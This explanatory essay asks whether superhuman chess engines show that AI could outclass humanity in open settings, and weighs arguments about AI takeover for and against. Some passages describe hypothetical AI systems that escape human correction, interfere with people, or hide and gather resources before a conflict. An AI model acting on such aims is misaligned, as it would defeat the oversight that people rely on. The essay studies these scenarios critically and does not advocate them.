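# Does superhuman chess show that AI can outperform humans in the real world?

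## What superhuman play in chess consists of

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns the move it rates best. Engines have beaten the strongest human players since the mid-2000s, and they are superhuman at chess in the sense that they reliably do better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions. Other programs are superhuman at the board game Go and at shogi, or Japanese chess. People who worry about advanced AI often cite these results as a preview of how humanity would fare against machines with better judgement than its own. Critics answer that a board game is closed and fully specified, so little follows from it for open settings, which lack a fixed list of moves, complete rules, free retries or an agreed score. Judging between these views requires knowing how the programs work, how far ahead of people they are, and how much of their success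 depends on the nature of the game.

### Search and evaluation

Most chess programs have had the same two parts. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), describes them as a search function, which simulates the look-ahead that human players do in their heads, and an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. Alan Turing proposed this combination in a 1952 paper.

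The search builds a tree of the engine's legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the engine's answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. The evaluation function scores the positions where the branches end. The program then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is, on the assumption that each side picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax. A move that captures a queen is therefore scored as a loss if the opponent can reply with checkmate.

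The tree soon grows too large to search in full, so engines skip parts of it. Suppose an engine has found a move that guarantees an even position, then tries another and sees that the opponent can win a knight in reply. It can stop examining the second move there, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work and never changes the answer.

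For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free engine built by volunteers. Stockfish measured features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and the mobility of the pieces, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so Stockfish first played out any pending captures and checks until the position was quiet.

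Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, was a design of this type on special hardware. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in New York in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that for the rematch the team doubled the size of the system and put much more knowledge of good and bad positions into the chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credit the evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games as well as the parallel hardware. Much of what beat Kasparov was human chess knowledge that a machine could apply very fast. Champions and engines played further big matches in 2002, 2003 and 2006, after which there was little reason to hold them.

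### Learning from the rules alone

This approach did not work as well in Go. Plaat recalls that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected grandmaster-level play to be at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that combined search with neural networks, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself (self-play), and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi in 2017.

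AlphaZero still searches and still evaluates, but nobody gives it any chess knowledge beyond the rules. In place of the handwritten evaluation stands a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. For a position *s* it produces two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

The network outputs **p**, which assigns a probability to each move, and *v*, which predicts the final result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high probability in **p**, and that have led to good positions in earlier simulations. The share of visits each move receives forms a new set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move.

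Training starts from random parameters. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, and at the end the rules supply the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. The program then adjusts θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the game's result, the second penalises any difference between the network's first guess about the move and the search's output, and the last discourages extreme parameter values. Most of the improvement comes from how the guess and the search interact. The search looks further ahead than the network alone, so its output is usually better than the first guess. Training moves the guess towards that output, which gives the next search a better starting point, and the cycle repeats.

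*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, the version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018, gives the fullest results. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and finished after about nine. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest, while searching 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Training took only nine hours partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, close to three billion in all, which is more than a human player could see in a lifetime.

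Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network architecture for all three games but trained a separate copy for each. Their general method therefore produced three systems that were each good at one game.

Chess engines have since merged the two traditions. Stockfish dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1 and now relies on neural networks inside a conventional search. Version 19, released in September 2026, uses networks trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

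### How large the lead is

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' numbers predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points lower than their opponent has an expected score of about 0.24, and one rated 400 points lower has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. At larger gaps, each further 400 points divides the expected score by roughly ten.

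Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, was rated 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect roughly three draws and no wins in 200 games against Stockfish. Engines are still improving, and the Stockfish developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18.

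An ordinary player has almost no chance against Stockfish. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives a personal rating of about 1100, converted from online play, and an estimate of 3549 for Stockfish 14. Dividing the 2,449-point gap by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.33 million, so the amateur's nominal chance is about 1 in 1.3 million.

That figure conveys the scale of the gap but is otherwise of little use. The formula gives an expected score, not a chance of winning, so one draw in 660,000 games with no wins would satisfy it equally well. Nobody has played the million games, either. The formula describes players close enough in strength to meet and sometimes upset each other, whereas at a gap of 2,400 points any upset would have some cause other than chess skill. titotal suspects that the true chance of winning is much lower, comparable to the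 chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

The two ratings may also not share a scale. Engines are rated almost entirely on games against other engines, so the lists measure differences between engines, but the overall level is more or less arbitrary. Pohl (2026), who runs one such list, writes that "realistic" Elo numbers have not existed for engines since they became superhuman. He labels his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, and anchors them by setting one version of Stockfish at 3854. The level can differ a good deal between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one chess variant with a shuffled starting position and 3829 in another. The formula gives an 1100 player a chance of about 1 in 30 million against the first rating and 1 in 7 million against the second.

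Draws, which are common in top-level chess, distort ratings in the other direction by compressing the scale, as Silver and colleagues point out. AlphaZero won about 26 games for every one it lost to Stockfish, but because it drew 839 of the 1,000, it scored only 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of some 52 rating points. Pohl scored the same 120,000 engine games twice, first individually and then in pairs. In each pair, two engines played the same opening with colours reversed, and the engine with the better total won the pair. Scoring by pairs widened the gap between the top and bottom engines on his list from 209 points to 519.

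Stockfish would beat Carlsen in a match, and Carlsen would beat titotal. But an Elo gap only describes results between particular opponents at one game, and even within chess it doesn't measure absolute quality. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating in 1997 as 2795, within ten points of Carlsen's today, and reports research in which players born later matched the engine's preferred move more often. Play improved, but the top rating hardly changed because everyone's opponents had improved too.

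### What makes chess a closed world

Chess has several properties that most human affairs lack, and the programs described above lean on nearly all of them.

- The rules are complete. Nothing can happen on the board that the rules do not cover.
- Both players have full information. VentureBeat, reporting on AlphaZero, explains the technical term "perfect information" as meaning that every decision can draw on all the events that came before it. There are no hidden cards.
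- The moves come from a fixed set. AlphaZero's network can attach a probability to every option because the whole list of options is known beforehand.
- The score is exact. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and no judge has to interpret it. In AlphaZero's training that single number is the only outside feedback.
- The program has a perfect simulator. When an engine imagines a move, the position it imagines is exactly the one that would arise.
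- Resets are free. A lost game costs a little electricity and the next one starts from the same position. Stockfish's volunteers had run more than 10.3 billion test games by November 2026.
- The human plays without outside help. Human-AI teams do exist in chess, but a player in an ordinary match may not consult an engine or a colleague.

A program like Deep Blue needs the complete rules and the perfect simulator, because without them its look-ahead would diverge from what could really happen. Self-play also needs the exact score, to tell better play from worse, and unlimited resets, to collect enough games. Go and shogi offer all of this too, so AlphaZero's success at three games shows that its method is general across closed worlds of this type, but leaves open how it would perform elsewhere.

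The ban on outside help determines whom an engine is compared with, but it has no bearing on how the engine becomes strong. The human side of an Elo gap is always one person playing alone, with the same clock and the same pieces as the engine (except in odds games, where the stronger side starts without certain pieces).

### Three claims in one sentence

"Chess shows that AI can beat us" sounds like a single claim. It contains three:

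1. Machines can exceed the best humans at some tasks that need thought.
2. The systems that did this, or the methods behind them, will work in open settings.
3. The margin in those settings will be as large as it is in chess.

Chess alone shows that machines can outperform humans at some thinking tasks, and hardly anyone now disputes this. It was still worth showing, because in 2015 a reasonable person could have believed that Go required an intuition no program would have for another decade. That belief proved wrong within a year. Stafford's claim that superhuman intelligence already exists is plainly true if it means that machines outperform humans at some thinking tasks.

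The dispute is mostly about open settings and about the margin. The serious claim about open settings is that the methods used in games (search, self-play and learning from a score), or whatever succeeds them, will keep working when the rules are incomplete and the score is a matter of opinion. Nobody expects a particular system such as Stockfish to work there. The game results cannot test the claim about methods, because they all come from settings with complete rules and an exact score.

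Even if the methods behind superhuman chess carry over perfectly to other tasks, the margin over humans might not. A machine might be reliably better than every human at some open-ended task but only slightly better, because luck decides much of the outcome or because the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do. It might also be far better than any single person but only a little better than a well-equipped organisation. Loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer stop or correct them, require AI to outperform humans in open settings by some margin. People disagree about whether that margin has to be anything like the one in chess.

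## The case that game results show humans can be far outclassed

A spectator who could never find a chess champion's moves can still be almost certain that the champion will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, based an argument on this in 2008. It helps explain why people who worry about AI so often cite chess when asked how a machine could defeat humanity. Their other main argument is that there is no reason to think human ability is the limit of what is possible. Both arguments are good, but on their own they establish less than some people who use them want.

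### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing Mr G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he can only look for the best move he can see himself, so he makes the same prediction for both. He therefore asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is the better player.

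He expects the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. There are an enormous number of such positions, and he can't say which one will occur. But the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to a Kasparov win rather than a draw or a win for Mr G, and the game can prove him wrong.

Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. AI safety writers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. The FAQ entry *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes it from the weaker player's point of view in chess. Someone facing Carlsen or Stockfish can prepare an opening and an answer to each likely reply,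 but they should still expect the plan to fail for a reason they can't foresee, because they would have planned for any reason they could.

The prediction has conditions. The passenger must know that the friend wants to get him there, that the friend can plan a route, and that the friend knows the city. Chess meets the equivalent conditions automatically: the rules fix what each player wants, ratings record how capable they are, and both can see the whole board. A ball in a pinball machine also reaches a predictable end by an unpredictable route, and a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Belief in Intelligence* uses it to bring out why the goal matters. The odds of each bounce are enough to show that the ball will reach the bottom. Odds on each of Kasparov's moves won't give the result unless one also knows that he is trying to win. (Perfectly accurate odds for every position would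 do it, but no spectator has them.)

In the airport example the passenger is happy with the result. The same reasoning applies whether the capable party is an ally or an opponent, so it supports expecting a capable AI to get what it aims at. Whether that would be bad for people depends on the aim.

In later talks Yudkowsky has replaced Kasparov with Stockfish in his chess example to answer a common challenge. Sceptics ask exactly how an AI would beat humanity, and treat a vague answer as a sign that the danger is imaginary. Yet hardly anyone can say how Stockfish will beat them, and nobody takes this as a reason to expect a draw. This answers the sceptics' inference, but it doesn't justify the same confidence that an AI would beat humanity. People are sure about Stockfish because engines have been beating humans for two decades, and no such record exists for conflicts between humanity and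 an AI. Anyone as sure about that case needs separate grounds for thinking that the AI would oppose humanity, that it would be competent, and that it would understand the environment it was acting in.

### An amateur against a grandmaster

According to titotal, Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, also likened humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur trying to beat a grandmaster. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Miles thought it pointless to work through the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent."

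Under the Elo formula, an amateur rated 1100 has an expected score of about 1 in 3,000 against a grandmaster rated 2500. That 1,400-point gap is nominally much larger than the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish, even though both players in Miles's example are human.

Miles was more guarded in a podcast interview, Byford and Miles (2021), *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*. He said that a plan which relies on containing or outwitting an AGI isn't guaranteed to fail, but is so far from guaranteed to succeed that it doesn't interest him. Someone who gave humanity an even chance of outwitting an AGI could still agree with Miles that relying on such a plan would be imprudent.

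The boldest version of the argument appears in the published description of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. According to the description, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, would crush humanity as easily as today's chess programs crush the best human players, and the conflict would not be close "or even especially interesting".

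### No reason to put the ceiling at human level

All of these comparisons assume that something could outclass humanity as thoroughly as Stockfish outclasses a club player. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this for most tasks that matter. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that machines have far surpassed people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks expose human limitations so badly. They argue that many other tasks have partly random outcomes, so some error is unavoidable, and trained people already come close to the best achievable result.

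In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, agrees that some tasks contain error that no predictor could remove, but sees no reason why the limit should match the best human performance. In field after field, people have called some genius the peak of human potential, and then someone better has come along. The group compares declaring the current leader unbeatable even in principle to clocking the fastest sprinter at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. It adds that better tools and methods raise performance further. It can't say whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but it is sure that McGwire on steroids outperformed Cobb without them.

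Its next argument is that skill has a long tail. The best player in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. The argument works even if skill follows an ordinary bell curve. The best of 100 people would then on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. How good the best person is therefore depends partly on population size, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present population were just large enough to contain the best possible performer. But on a bell curve the gains shrink as the population grows. Multiplying the population by 10,000 adds 2.4 standard deviations, and multiplying it by a further 8,000 adds only 1.5. The argument is a reason to expect that some improvement on the best person alive is possible, but it gives very little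 indication of how much.

The AI Futures Project also appeals to evolution. Human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where survival didn't depend on being the best possible forecaster, so it would be surprising if natural selection had produced one. If selection has continued to raise intelligence since the start of farming, as some evidence suggests, then people had not reached a maximum before that. Yudkowsky adds a physical argument in his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). A human brain has to fit through a woman's hips at birth and run on about twenty watts, and neither constraint applies to a computer the size of a large building.

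The evolutionary argument seems strongest for abilities such as chess that made no difference to survival until recently. It is weaker for persuasion, which presumably mattered a great deal on the savanna. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. The dispute over persuasion and forecasting depends on evidence specific to those skills.

Chess is the best-documented case in which people could check whether the best humans play close to the limit of the game. In 1997 Kasparov was the latest in a long line of champions, and engines later played far better than he did. The world champion's level was therefore far below what was possible, and the same is true of Go.

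People do sometimes reach a game's ceiling, however. Anyone who has learned tic-tac-toe can draw with any machine, because the game is too small for further skill to help. Commenters on titotal's post use this to compare games by size. Chess is much larger than tic-tac-toe, but engines may be approaching its ceiling, since their games against each other mostly end in draws and some people suspect that the best engines could already draw against a perfect player. One commenter expects the physical world to be so much larger than chess that humans perform in it like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. This is an intuition, and the commenter offers no measurement to support it. The general argument shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that people are at the ceiling in some field, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still try to meet that burden one task at a time.

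### Mozart and the tree shrew

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more basic objection, which is that intelligence isn't well defined, especially across species, and that no one can measure it on a single scale. If so, "far more intelligent than humans" may not mean anything. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

The AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence isn't well defined by comparing it to size. It draws on *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a satirical 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size isn't well defined either. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide might count as larger or smaller than a person, and a hot-air balloon's size might be negative if measured by weight. These puzzles give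 no reason to doubt that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, the group argues, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about both Mozart and the shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart were due in a few years, it would be right to describe him as "more intelligent".

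*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* expands on how a ranking can be useful even when the underlying skill is complicated. Its main character, Mr Humman, is a mediocre club player who believes that he belongs to a "top tier" within which nobody is better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master rated 2400, which would be accurate only if his own rating were about 2330. When he loses, he puts it down to luck. He also says that no single number could sum up a player's style, since one player is good at forks and another at skewers.

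His neighbour Tessa answers that Elo ratings work because if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. They don't require a single number inside anyone's head. The pattern comes from thousands of small differences, position by position, in how good each player's likely move is. These differences mostly favour the same player, so a single scale summarizes them fairly. Tessa also observes that Humman's reasoning, applied to minds in general, would prove that a person can't be smarter than a squirrel.

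These replies show that the claim makes sense, but not that it's true of AI. The tree-shrew example works because the gap is so wide that every reasonable measure gives the same ranking, and people disagree about whether AI will open a gap like that. Years of games have shown that Tessa's arrows line up in chess. In the story, the International Master himself calls chess a "smaller universe" than the Earth, one in which a player can simply be better than another, and he allows that Humman could teach him plenty about other things. A future AI might be well ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in handling a hostile committee, and a single line would then be a poor summary. The joke also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to talk about power, because what each side can do in a conflict matters more than how clever it is.

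### From existence proof to forecast

People who cite chess may be making a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim is that machines far exceed the best humans in at least one demanding intellectual task, so the human level is not a general limit. Those who make it may also use chess to illustrate what being outclassed is like. The strong claim is that chess predicts how large the gap would be in the real world, so humanity's chances against a superintelligent AI would be about as good as a grandmaster's against Stockfish.

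People who make this modest use of game results can have very different attitudes to AI. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, written soon after AlphaGo's victory, admitted that AI had nothing like the flexible intelligence of humans and that no program could pass a first-grade reading test. It warned that this apparent safety might be an illusion, but it based the warning on a survey of AI scientists, not on AlphaGo's victory. Stafford starts from the same superhuman chess programs and offers readers a "message of hope".

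The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes one of the strongest claims about AI's lead over humans at chess. Its author imagines all the world's grandmasters working together against AlphaZero, with a whole day for each move, and would bet their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the humans won one. The bet ignores draws, though, and with that much time the grandmasters might draw many games. If they could keep drawing, they would not have been crushed. The author calls AlphaZero godlike from only one point of view, and concludes from the case that superintelligence would not mean omnipotence.

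The existence proof supports a forecast only if we assume that AI will become as dominant in general as engines are at chess. The arguments against a human ceiling suggest that this could happen, but they don't show that it will. The forecast also relies on three premises that are true of chess by design: that events amount to a contest, that skill decides it, and that the AI can act by means comparable to its opponents'. People who make the forecast defend all three to some extent, mostly with arguments that have little to do with chess.

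Chess is a contest in which one player's win is the other's loss, and neither can propose a trade. An AI and humanity would be in that position only if the AI wanted things that people couldn't let it have. Miles argues that this could follow from a harmless-looking instruction. An AGI whose only goal was to predict the weather would do better with more sensors, so it would count any patch of ground without one as wasted. People are also hard to predict, which would give it a reason to interfere with them. Miles adds that a system that cared only about tomorrow's forecast might be safe, so the example depends on an AI with a single, long-term goal. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman expects a superior civilisation to prefer trade to conquest, and Tessa replies that Western settlers did not find trade with Native Americans as profitable as taking their land. These arguments are about what AI systems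 will want and what they could gain from conflict, so chess results neither strengthen nor weaken them.

Miles points out that no agent could achieve anything in a completely chaotic universe, because its actions would have no reliable effects. The actual universe has regular causes and effects, so he thinks a capable agent could exert a lot of control over it. One of titotal's commenters objects that much of the universe is chaotic in the physicist's sense. Somebody far cleverer than a meteorologist still couldn't predict the weather on a given day next year, and an advantage that helps only on average might not help in a single struggle for world domination.

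This objection is compatible with the world being a much bigger game than chess. A game's size limits how good a player can become, while chance limits how often the better player wins, and a game can be large and also involve a lot of chance. The important question is whether a conflict with an AI would be decided by a single chance event or by thousands of decisions, over which a small edge could add up.

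The AI would not need to be better at everything, either. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, describes a chess position in which an engine recommended a line as winning but, once the players stepped through the moves, evaluated it as a draw. Engines still have such blind spots after years of work by thousands of contributors, yet they beat every human. Tessa makes a similar point when she says that the International Master's game has weaknesses but Humman can't find them. This is a fair use of chess, because it shows that a player with uneven abilities can still dominate completely. But these weaknesses seldom come up in play, and an AI might have some that matter all the time.

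**Comparable means.** Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI at odds with humanity would start with no army and would depend on people for electricity and hardware. To make this point, titotal answered Miles by beating Stockfish with an extra queen. Yudkowsky doesn't think that skill at chess confers any power beyond the board. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he notes that a novice can't foresee a strong program's moves but knows it won't upset the board. The worry is about systems that aren't confined to a game. Miles describes a general AI as a narrow one whose domain is physical reality. An AI that fits this description has the means to act almost by definition, so the remaining doubt is whether anyone will build one and what resources it would start with.

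Several of titotal's commenters argue that a clever but weak party would hide, make allies and gather resources before starting a fight. They say a scenario in which the AI goes to war while outgunned assumes that it plans less well than a person would. Another observes that taking turns in chess stops a faster thinker from making more moves than its opponent, whereas in real time it could make a thousand moves to its opponent's one.

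In Yudkowsky's story, Humman insists that a machine would always need human hands and just as many experiments as before. Tessa cites AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers once had to work out by slow X-ray methods. She also cites viruses that an AI model designed to infect bacteria, some of which worked at the first attempt. Both examples are real, and they show that AI can reduce the laboratory work a result requires. In both cases, though, people owned the laboratory, chose the goal and made the molecules. The examples are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up invention, but much weaker evidence that it could build things its owners didn't want.

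## The case that open settings are unlike chess

A person playing a chess engine has to play alone, but people in conflict with a hostile AI could use every tool they had, including other AI systems. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Barak and Edelman use this difference to argue against loss-of-control scenarios. They wrote in 2022, when GPT-3 was still the standard example of a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology and restated it in November 2026.

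### Humans with AI against AI

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people within decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific research. For the sake of argument, they also grant that a single system will one day do far better than all of today's humans across many fields. They dispute only that such a system could take control.

Barak and Edelman start with calculators. "Computer" used to be a job title, and NASA still employed human computers in the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now outdoes any of them at arithmetic, and nobody fears it. Barak and Edelman accept that chess engines are more worrying, for three reasons. First, a human partner adds nothing to a modern engine. Second, nobody fully understands how a program such as AlphaZero picks its moves. Third, reinforcement learning (training by reward) produced a program that will give up its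 queen to win later. A system that could make such sacrifices in the real world, for aims that people didn't share, would be dangerous.

But people own the calculators, and they would own a great deal of AI too. By the time anyone could build an AI capable of taking over, engineers would be using AI to write and check code, and biologists would be using it to work on proteins. A hostile AI would have to be stronger than people with these tools, which is harder than being stronger than humanity today. Whether it could be depends on what sort of AI people could safely use, so Barak and Edelman classify AI systems by their goals.

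In their definition, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal, within whatever other aims and limits it had. A goal is long-term if it takes planning on the scale of taking over the world and killing everyone, in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Examples include maximising a company's market value over ten years or a country's GDP over a generation. Short-term goals include designing a cheap bridge for a given amount of traffic, writing a program to a specification and choosing shares to hold for a week. Winning a game of chess is also a short-term goal, even at a superhuman level. A system with short-term goals can still act on its own, for example by driving a car or placing trades.

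Besides length, the two kinds of goal differ in how easily people can judge the work. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, and a customer can judge a finished program. But nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with much confidence until someone has tried it.

Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. Somebody will build a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
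2. In several key domains, AIs with long-term goals will be so much better than all other AIs that any company or country that did without them would fall far behind.

They don't dispute the first hypothesis but argue against the second. If the second is false, people can use only short-term systems and lose little. A hostile long-term AI might still exist, but its opponents would be about as well equipped.

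This reasoning shows that an AI victory wouldn't be inevitable, which is roughly what Barak and Edelman set out to show. It doesn't show that people would be safe. Even a well-matched side can lose, and people might not notice the conflict, or might not work together, until it was too late to use the resources they had.

### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. If the second hypothesis were true, the all-AI firm should win easily, but they expect its advantage to be small, if it has one at all.

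Barak and Edelman base this on how each firm would make its big decisions. An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend one, but it has to justify the recommendation by a goal its boss can understand and measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive could follow a strategy that had no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every possible series of replies. The owners would have to follow it blindly for years, since they would gain nothing by stopping halfway. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, because boards already struggle to judge human executives. They also doubt that such intricate strategies would work in a world as unpredictable as ours. They can't rule out an AI executive with superhuman intuition for business,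 but they saw no sign of one in what deep learning had achieved.

The comparison covers the quality of decisions but not their speed or number. If the AI engineers in the first firm produce more work than their boss can read, the boss either slows the firm down or starts approving work without understanding it. In the second case, the firm has a human executive in name only. Some sceptics may expect this to happen eventually. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thinks Narayanan is imagining a gradual path to systems that could "autonomously run a whole company without human input".

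Barak and Edelman's best answer is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks can learn it. A human executive could therefore check good work without being able to produce it. The argument is persuasive for proofs, designs and programs, but it can't cover long-term strategy, which they say nobody can assess in advance. For strategy, they need a separate argument that greater skill would be of little use.

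### Skill and the length of the plan

Barak and Edelman draw this argument from weather forecasting. A sophisticated model does far better than a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks further ahead, and eventually it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same pattern wherever many unpredictable agents interact. They cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to skip questions so easy that a rule of thumb will do and questions so hard that effort doesn't help. They think AI will have a similar "sweet spot" at moderate time horizons, so an AI engineer might far outclass a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would be only slightly better than a human one.

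Some anecdotes from business support this case. Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and NeXT, which were similar companies, and people still argue about whether Jack Welch, another celebrated executive, was a success. If leadership were a skill like chess, its results should be more consistent and easier to recognise.

The weather comparison, however, is about predicting a distant outcome from a fixed starting point, which planners seldom have to do. A ship's captain who can't forecast the weather for a whole voyage can still reach port by changing course each day. Chess engines similarly pick one move at a time and search again after each reply, without foreseeing the whole game. An AI with a ten-year aim could likewise combine a vague plan with excellent decisions each week, and Barak and Edelman grant that AI will be excellent at short-term decisions.

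One good reply is that the human side would also have excellent short-term AI. But the argument that people would be protected then depends mostly on the assumption that both sides can draw on similar short-term skill. It depends less than it first appeared to on the unpredictability of the distant future.

### What Swedish army tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman also look for their pattern among people. They reason that AI's main advantage will be processing large amounts of information quickly, and that intelligence tests roughly measure this ability in humans. If this ability were the key to leadership, leaders should have very high scores. A study by Dal Bó and colleagues reports the average army enlistment test scores of Swedish men in various occupations.

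| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The executives and politicians all rank below the professionals on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large company would outscore about 80 per cent of men and the average doctor about 88 per cent, yet the company head earned three times as much as the doctor. Barak and Edelman say that if processing skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

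No occupation in the table comes close to that, not even doctors, although Barak and Edelman name medicine as a field that demands more cognitive skill than leadership. No group could have reached it. The Swedish army scores its recruits from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean.

The differences in the table are also small and inconsistent. Heads of large companies score almost the same as lawyers. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85 standard deviations. A larger company involves more people, which is one of the things that make a goal long-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. By their argument, test ability should matter least for chief executives of the largest companies, but they have the highest scores in the group.

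Who gets a job is also a different question from what skill would achieve in it. Medical schools select heavily on grades, so doctors would tend to have high scores even if medicine didn't require them. People become chief executives through ambition, contacts, a talent for handling others and sometimes inheritance. Their modest scores suggest that boards don't choose on test ability, but don't show how a company would do under someone with far more of it. Barak and Edelman answer in a footnote that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would probably have hired cleverer ones already if it helped. That is reasonable for existing candidates, but no board has ever been able to hire someone ten standard deviations above the mean, so hiring decisions can't show what such a candidate would be worth.

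The Swedish figures are weak evidence about what makes a good executive. They are almost no evidence about AI, because even perfect data on human leaders would cover only the human range of ability. Nobody could have used the test scores of NASA's human computers to predict how far a calculator would outdo them. The weather argument doesn't depend on the Swedish figures, and it is the better argument.

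### One good plan might be enough

One reader of the essay was surprised that a scientist would describe science as short-term work. The reader cited Richard Hamilton, who laid out a route to proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, when it was far from obvious that the route would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. The reader added that good software engineers also plan far ahead, while many companies think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

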